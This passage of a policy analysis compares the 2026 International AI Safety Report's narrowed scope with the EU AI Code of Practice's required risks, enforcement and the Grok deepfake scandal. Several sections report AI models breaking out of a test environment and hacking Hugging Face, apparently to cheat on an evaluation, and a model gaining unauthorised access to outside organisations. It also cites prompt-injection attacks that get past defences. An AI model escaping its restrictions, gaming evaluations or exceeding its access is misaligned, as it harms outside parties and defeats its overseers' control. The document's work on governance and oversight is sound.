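After the first edition, the UK government said that the second would "build on the content of the first", without mentioning that it would leave out almost half the risks. Bengio wrote in his foreword that he and his team had narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation", but he did not say who was consulted or whether anyone objected.

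The report's new focus is on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". It gives two reasons for this focus: policymakers most need a careful review of the evidence where the science is least developed, and other bodies, particularly the UN's new scientific panel, were going to cover the broader effects of AI. A footnote acknowledges that the 2025 edition had also addressed "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The footnote does not mention market concentration or the global divide, so the report gives no specific explanation for dropping them.

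They also noted that the Bletchley Declaration distinguished frontier risks from broader concerns such as human rights and fairness. But the first edition had the same mandate from Bletchley and covered both, so the mandate allowed a narrow scope but did not require one.

The definition of emerging risks is close to the test in the EU Code, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it is hard to apply consistently for much the same reason. The 2026 edition still covers sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images, though these do not depend on the most advanced models. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had reported that modified versions of freely downloadable image generators were the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Bias, meanwhile, had some claim to be an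 emerging risk, because Bengio and colleagues had reported in January 2025 that researchers were finding new and subtler forms of it.

Dropping the section on bias could be a sensible use of limited pages, since bias was already well documented and another review might add little. But scams are well documented too, and they kept their section. The argument is also weak for the environment, because AI's use of energy and water was growing quickly and its future course was uncertain.

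The two lists now resemble each other more than they did in 2025. The Report covers all four risks that the EU Code requires companies to assess, although its section on weapons leaves out nuclear and radiological ones. It no longer has sections on discrimination, privacy or the environment, which the EU's drafters had left among their examples. The Report is still broader than the Code in some ways, because it covers jobs, reliability and criminal content. According to the Report, including a risk "does not necessarily imply" that it is likely, severe or in need of policy action.

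At least five of the thirteen Chairs and Vice-Chairs of the EU Code also worked on the 2026 edition: Bengio, Marietje Schaake, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Privitera and Markus Anderljung. Privitera advised Bengio during the planning phase, from February to July 2025. In those same months, the EU's drafters moved discrimination off their required list and finished the Code. There is no evidence that one decision caused the other, but the overlap again makes the agreement between the lists weaker evidence.

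### How the wording of disagreement changed

Both editions report that experts disagree about loss of control. In the 2025 edition, some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition reports only two views, that loss of control is implausible and that it is "sufficiently likely" to "merit attention" because of its potential severity.

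The new version is shorter, but it groups people who expect loss of control with those who think it improbable but still worth preparing for. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition would not learn from this passage that some experts think loss of control is likely. The change does not clearly favour either side, because the passage also omits how many of the worried experts consider the risk small.

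The contributors also described their general disagreements more mildly in 2026, writing that they "differ on some points" rather than disagree on "several questions, minor and major". They then stressed their shared belief in open scientific discussion.

The second edition is more informative on the pace of progress. Its range is about as wide as in 2025, but it adds four OECD scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration, and forecasts from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecast is that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. Readers can later check whether forecasts like this were right. There is no comparable figure for how many experts hold each view on loss of control.

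### The panel and the American withdrawal

Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department was the American member of the first edition's Expert Advisory Panel. In July 2025, the membership list of Bengio's panel still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. Australia and the Philippines had vacant seats then, just as the planning phase was ending, so they may have had less say in the new scope than other countries.

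By February 2026, the United States was no longer on the list. The abstract of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to 29 nations, down from 30, in addition to the EU, the UN and the OECD. All the other countries from the first edition remained, including China.

When the Report launched, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support the final text, although it had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The administration may have objected to something in the Report, or it may have been avoiding international commitments in general, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

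The refusal had little effect on the text, because governments do not have to approve it. But the Report depends on governments to use it, and the United States is home to most of the leading developers.

The statement that the Panel "provided technical feedback only" was also missing from the contributors' page of the January 2025 edition, and first appeared in an update that October. It makes the Report easier for governments to tolerate, because their nominees can take part without appearing to accept a policy. The official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, therefore slightly overstated the Panel's support when it described the Report as "backed by" the Panel.

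### The writers and reviewers

Bengio's writing team grew from 29 people to 33 and was led by Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Only 13 of the 33 had written for the first edition. Those who left include Emma Strubell, who has studied the energy use of AI models, Deborah Raji, who has studied bias in facial recognition, and Shayne Longpre, who works on the sources and licensing of training data. The new writers include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The changes fit the new scope, but it is unclear whether people left because the report no longer covered their subjects.

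As in the 2024 interim edition, none of the writers had an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The number of senior advisers fell from 32 to 24, though sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan remained alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The number of outside organisations reviewing the report rose from 33 to 48, with 30 from civil society and 18 from industry. OpenAI took part this time, while the Chinese developer Zhipu did not. New reviewers from poorer countries included the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda and the Indian industry association NASSCOM. Still no trade union took part, although the edition has a section on jobs. About 70 individuals also reviewed parts of the text informally, including David Evan Harris, who had publicly opposed removing discrimination from the EU list.

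### The updates between editions

Bengio's team published two shorter "Key Updates" in the autumn of 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. The problem had already appeared in the first edition, to which Bengio added a late note on OpenAI's o3 model.

The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. It reported that AI agents could succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. It concentrated on biological risks, cyber security, human oversight, jobs and AI's influence on people's beliefs, where Bengio and his co-writers saw the most important new evidence. All five stayed in the February edition. Bias, privacy and the environment were not among the update's main subjects,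 so the narrower focus was already visible four months before Bengio explained it.

The November update, on safeguards, found that attackers who hid malicious instructions in the material given to a model could still get past its defences about half the time within ten attempts. It also reported that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025.

### Reception in India and since

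India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords as host of the coming summit. He linked AI safety to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. The new edition had dropped the 2025 edition's section on this problem, the global divide in AI research. Vaishnaw also listed "concentration of power" among the new edition's subjects, though none of its eight risk sections is about that.

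Bengio seems to share the minister's interest in the subject. In a Transformer interview on the day of the launch (*Yoshua Bengio*), he worried that people were paying too little attention to how AI could help create monopolies or keep politicians in power. The old section on market concentration would have covered only part of this, because it was mostly about many organisations depending on the same few systems. Still, it is odd that the report dropped the section closest to a danger its Chair considers neglected.

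He did not expect the summit to produce treaties, but hoped it would help countries coordinate informally. Governments could also find things in the Report that suited them. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, highlighted the Report's discussion of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

The best defence of the tighter scope was the UN panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026. The report's seven areas included the environment, human rights, democracy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). As the panel's co-chair, Bengio was well placed to divide the work between the two reports. The UN report also reached more governments. It informed a Geneva meeting to which the UN had invited all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals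 a widening US-China divide* (2026).

But the UN panel had published nothing when the February edition came out, so for five months neither group had a current international assessment of the subjects that Bengio's writers had dropped. The division of labour is also incomplete, since both reports cover human autonomy and the economy, and the UN panel does not name copyright among its seven areas.

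Part of the report's section on loss of control soon became outdated. In February, the report listed three conditions for loss of control: an AI system must have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them harmfully, and operate somewhere that gives it the opportunity. It judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities and that researchers had seen only rudimentary versions of them, in laboratory settings. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a brief on the incident, described in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel found that all three conditions had been present in a real system.

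This does not directly contradict the February judgement, because the two groups defined loss of control differently. The International AI Safety Report defined it as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop the agents. The UN panel's definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping one incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

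## The EU list in use, August 2025 to December 2026

The four required risks in the EU Code have stayed the same since July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed the Code, and the Commission began enforcing the duties behind it in August 2026. By then, a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok had led lawmakers to ban tools that make such images under another part of the AI Act. The AI Office had also turned its attention to automated AI research, which the drafters had merged into the loss of control risk.

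### Who signed

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, such as the French company Pleias, whose models are probably not powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

Nine of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments signed at least part of the Code. One of the nine, Mistral, had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Under the Code, Mistral must write a framework that covers all four required risks if one of its models counts as posing systemic risk.

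Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, but he didn't single out any of the four risks. The risk list would still have meant extra work for Meta, whose own framework covered neither loss of control nor manipulation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu are not listed as signatories either.

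xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it complained that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright rules "over-reach". It acknowledged that one portion promoted AI safety. xAI therefore has to assess the four required risks like any other signatory, but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

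### Approval and the first enforcement

The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) in *EU AI Act*. The endorsement came three weeks after the Code was published and a day before the Act's duties for model providers took effect. In March, the politicians who had negotiated the Act had asked the Commission to reject any code that failed to protect fundamental rights. The approval suggests that the Commission thought the final text protected those rights well enough.

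The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That year ended on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, and the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Signatories can still be fined, but Latham & Watkins expected the Office to take their commitments into account when setting the amount. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

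Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the Office unit that would use the new powers. The Code's Chairs had recommended a safety unit of 100.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

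Two incidents that summer gave the Office more specific questions to ask. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on their evaluation, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

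The Office asked both companies for information because it found their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

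The incidents involved two of the required risks, cyber offence and loss of control. In March 2025, Hugging Face had asked the drafters to make loss of control optional, comparing it to science fiction. Sixteen months later, the company was the victim of an AI system that had escaped its developer's restrictions. People stopped the agents, but the incident makes it much harder to argue that loss of control is too speculative for companies to assess.

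It is less clear whether the AI Act applied to the OpenAI incident. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when the incident happened. A risk on the required list can therefore cause harm at a stage the law may not cover.

### The Signatory Taskforce

In early 2026, the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, for signatories to discuss how to apply the Code. Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that its members are companies that have signed the Code and chosen to join, as most signatories have. It must meet at least once a year. It can comment on guidance, discuss new research and collect views from outsiders, but it cannot change the Code.

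The third meeting covered two difficult parts of the safety chapter, harmful manipulation and forecasting when models will reach higher levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. If a forecast puts that date too late, a company could lack safeguards when it needs them.

The other subject was how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. These are harder to identify than chemical attack scenarios, because advertising and political campaigns also try to change what people believe and do. Before a company can design a test, it has to decide which kinds of influence are harmful and large enough to count. OpenAI's compliance framework still had no tiers for manipulation in May 2026, which suggests that companies needed guidance.

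At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how companies could assess risks using information about a model's real-world use, which it said could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The Office's position supports more monitoring, which OpenAI prefers for many manipulation risks, but gives companies little reason to skip the earlier tests.

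The members also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may change its approach to safety if competitors have released potentially unsafe models. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar provision. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

Civil society groups are not members of the Taskforce. The AI Office may hold public consultations on its guidance, and it publishes summaries of the Taskforce's meetings. But the summaries are brief and leave out commercially confidential material, so outsiders can't easily tell which interpretations the companies argued for. There was a similar imbalance during the drafting, when model providers had their own workshops with the Chairs.

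Campaigners do have seats on the Advisory Forum, a separate body that the AI Act set up to advise the Commission and the AI Board. On 16 November 2026, its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs, to represent non-commercial views. She had been among the most prominent critics of removing discrimination from the required list. As co-chair she can raise the issue with officials regularly, but the Forum has no power over the Code.

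### Grok and sexualised images

In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature on xAI's social media platform, X. Users began asking it to undress women in photographs other people had posted. The non-profit organisation AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from the week to 1 January. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. About 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18, not necessarily in minimal clothing. Simple requests were enough, so users did not have to get round any safeguards.

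Regulators reacted within days:

- French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January.
- The Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok until the end of 2026.
- Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January, the day Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.
- California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January.

X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced further restrictions on 15 January. By then, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, but on 20 January AI Forensics could still use Grok to make sexualised images of people.

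On 26 January, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of child sexual abuse material, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching the new functions, as the law requires.

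AI Forensics wanted the AI Office to investigate xAI under the Code as well. It argued that xAI had committed to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII), citing Appendix 1.4. But that appendix lists the four required risks, while CSAM and NCII are among the examples in Appendix 1.1. xAI had to consider them but could decide they were not systemic risks of its model. There is no public record of an investigation under the Code, and it is not known whether xAI considered and rejected these risks.

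The AI Act gives the Digital Services Act priority in such cases. Under recital 118, a company can presume that it meets the AI Act's duties on systemic risk if its model is part of a very large platform, unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, argued that Grok could count as a "related system" of X, in which case X would have to assess the chatbot and the model behind it. But Grok also had its own website and apps, which the Digital Services Act did not cover. AI Forensics reported that the images people were making there were much more explicit.

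The scandal then led to a ban on sexual deepfakes in the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the law and postpone some of its rules. The proposal did not include the ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Parliament insisted on it after the Grok affair, and negotiators agreed to it on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

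Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU for making CSAM or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such uses, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains. The safeguards rule matters because Grok is a general chatbot, and xAI could have said that undressing people was not its purpose.

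The new ban partly supports the drafters' choice because it applies to any AI system, including cheap apps built on models too weak to fall under the safety chapter.

The drafters argued in March 2025 that other laws dealt better with the serious harms left off the list. Lawmakers evidently found those laws inadequate for sexual images, since they agreed on a new ban fourteen months later. The Commission could investigate X under the Digital Services Act, but only after Grok had produced thousands of sexual images.

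A required entry might have prevented some of this harm. If xAI's image model fell under the safety chapter, the company would have had to test it for NCII before release, and even a basic test would probably have revealed the problem. But xAI might have ignored the result. The Commission could not yet fine model providers in January 2026, and signatories were still in their year of leniency.

### What has happened to the other laws

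The drafters' argument that other laws were better suited to dealing with discrimination has also become weaker. They had pointed to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Until then, companies don't have to follow them, and the Code still doesn't require model providers to assess the risk of discrimination.

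The Digital Services Act, however, now covers more of the gap than it did in 2025. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI must assess the service's risks to fundamental rights, elections and children. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. She still considers the AI Act necessary, because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train models. She wants the Commission's two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments.

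### Automated AI research

Automated AI research lost its separate entry in December 2024, but by late 2026 the AI Office was following it separately. On 16 November, the Office presented the Advisory Forum with a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. That autumn, Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra had warned that self-improving AI was making oversight harder, and noted that Anthropic was giving AI a growing share of its development work.

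OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, seem to have interpreted the Code differently. OpenAI's compliance framework sets tiers for AI self-improvement under loss of control, whereas Anthropic names automated research only in its voluntary policy. If the Code had made AI self-improvement a separate required entry, both companies would have had to set tiers for it under the Code. A voluntary policy is a weaker substitute because the company can rewrite it at any time.

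The current entry also leaves out dangers that have little to do with losing control, such as one company gaining an overwhelming lead over its rivals. That danger now comes under "concentration of power", which is only one of the Code's examples.

Restoring the old entry would solve only part of the problem, because much of this research takes place inside companies, with unreleased models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argued that the AI Act may cover such models too. The Act's recital 97 leaves out models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company could call its research model internal, and the AI Office could reply that the company needed it to build its next commercial model. The Code's drafters could not settle this question, because a code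 cannot extend the law.

The break-in at Hugging Face is weak evidence for or against a separate entry. The models were trying to cheat on a test, not to improve themselves, and the existing entries on loss of control and cyber offence describe what happened fairly well. The stronger argument for a separate entry is that OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about what the same text required.

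### How the list can change

Only a revision of the Code can add or remove a required risk. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage reviews of codes when circumstances change. It has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by the summer of 2027, but it could act earlier in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the law. The Office may propose a "streamlined process" for updates, so the next revision might involve less consultation than the three rounds of 2024 and 2025.

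Guidance is quicker and can affect how companies interpret the existing entries. For example, the European Commission has explained how the Code's provisions on autonomy and tool use apply to models behind AI agents, though it called its views on agents preliminary. On 28 October 2026, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of a different part of the Code, about who inside a company should be responsible for managing risks. Such documents can make the Code clearer or more demanding in practice, but they don't change the list.

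Under Article 90, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts can issue a formal alert to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers against the provider, but the alert would not add a fifth required risk to the list.

Harmonised standards could eventually matter more than the Code, because providers that follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover. The people who wrote them might also choose different risks. But by October 2026 the Commission had still not requested any for general-purpose models, and the experience with high-risk systems suggests a long wait. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

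Lawmakers can also bypass the list, as they did when they passed a ban after the Grok scandal. The ban took effect eleven months after the first investigation, much sooner than the Code's two-year review would have taken place.

The Commission had not announced a revision of the required risks by early December 2026. Some of the pressure on it that autumn was about enforcement instead. The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders (described in Uuk). They asked the Commission to enforce the existing Code fully, using fines or removing models from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their own test results.
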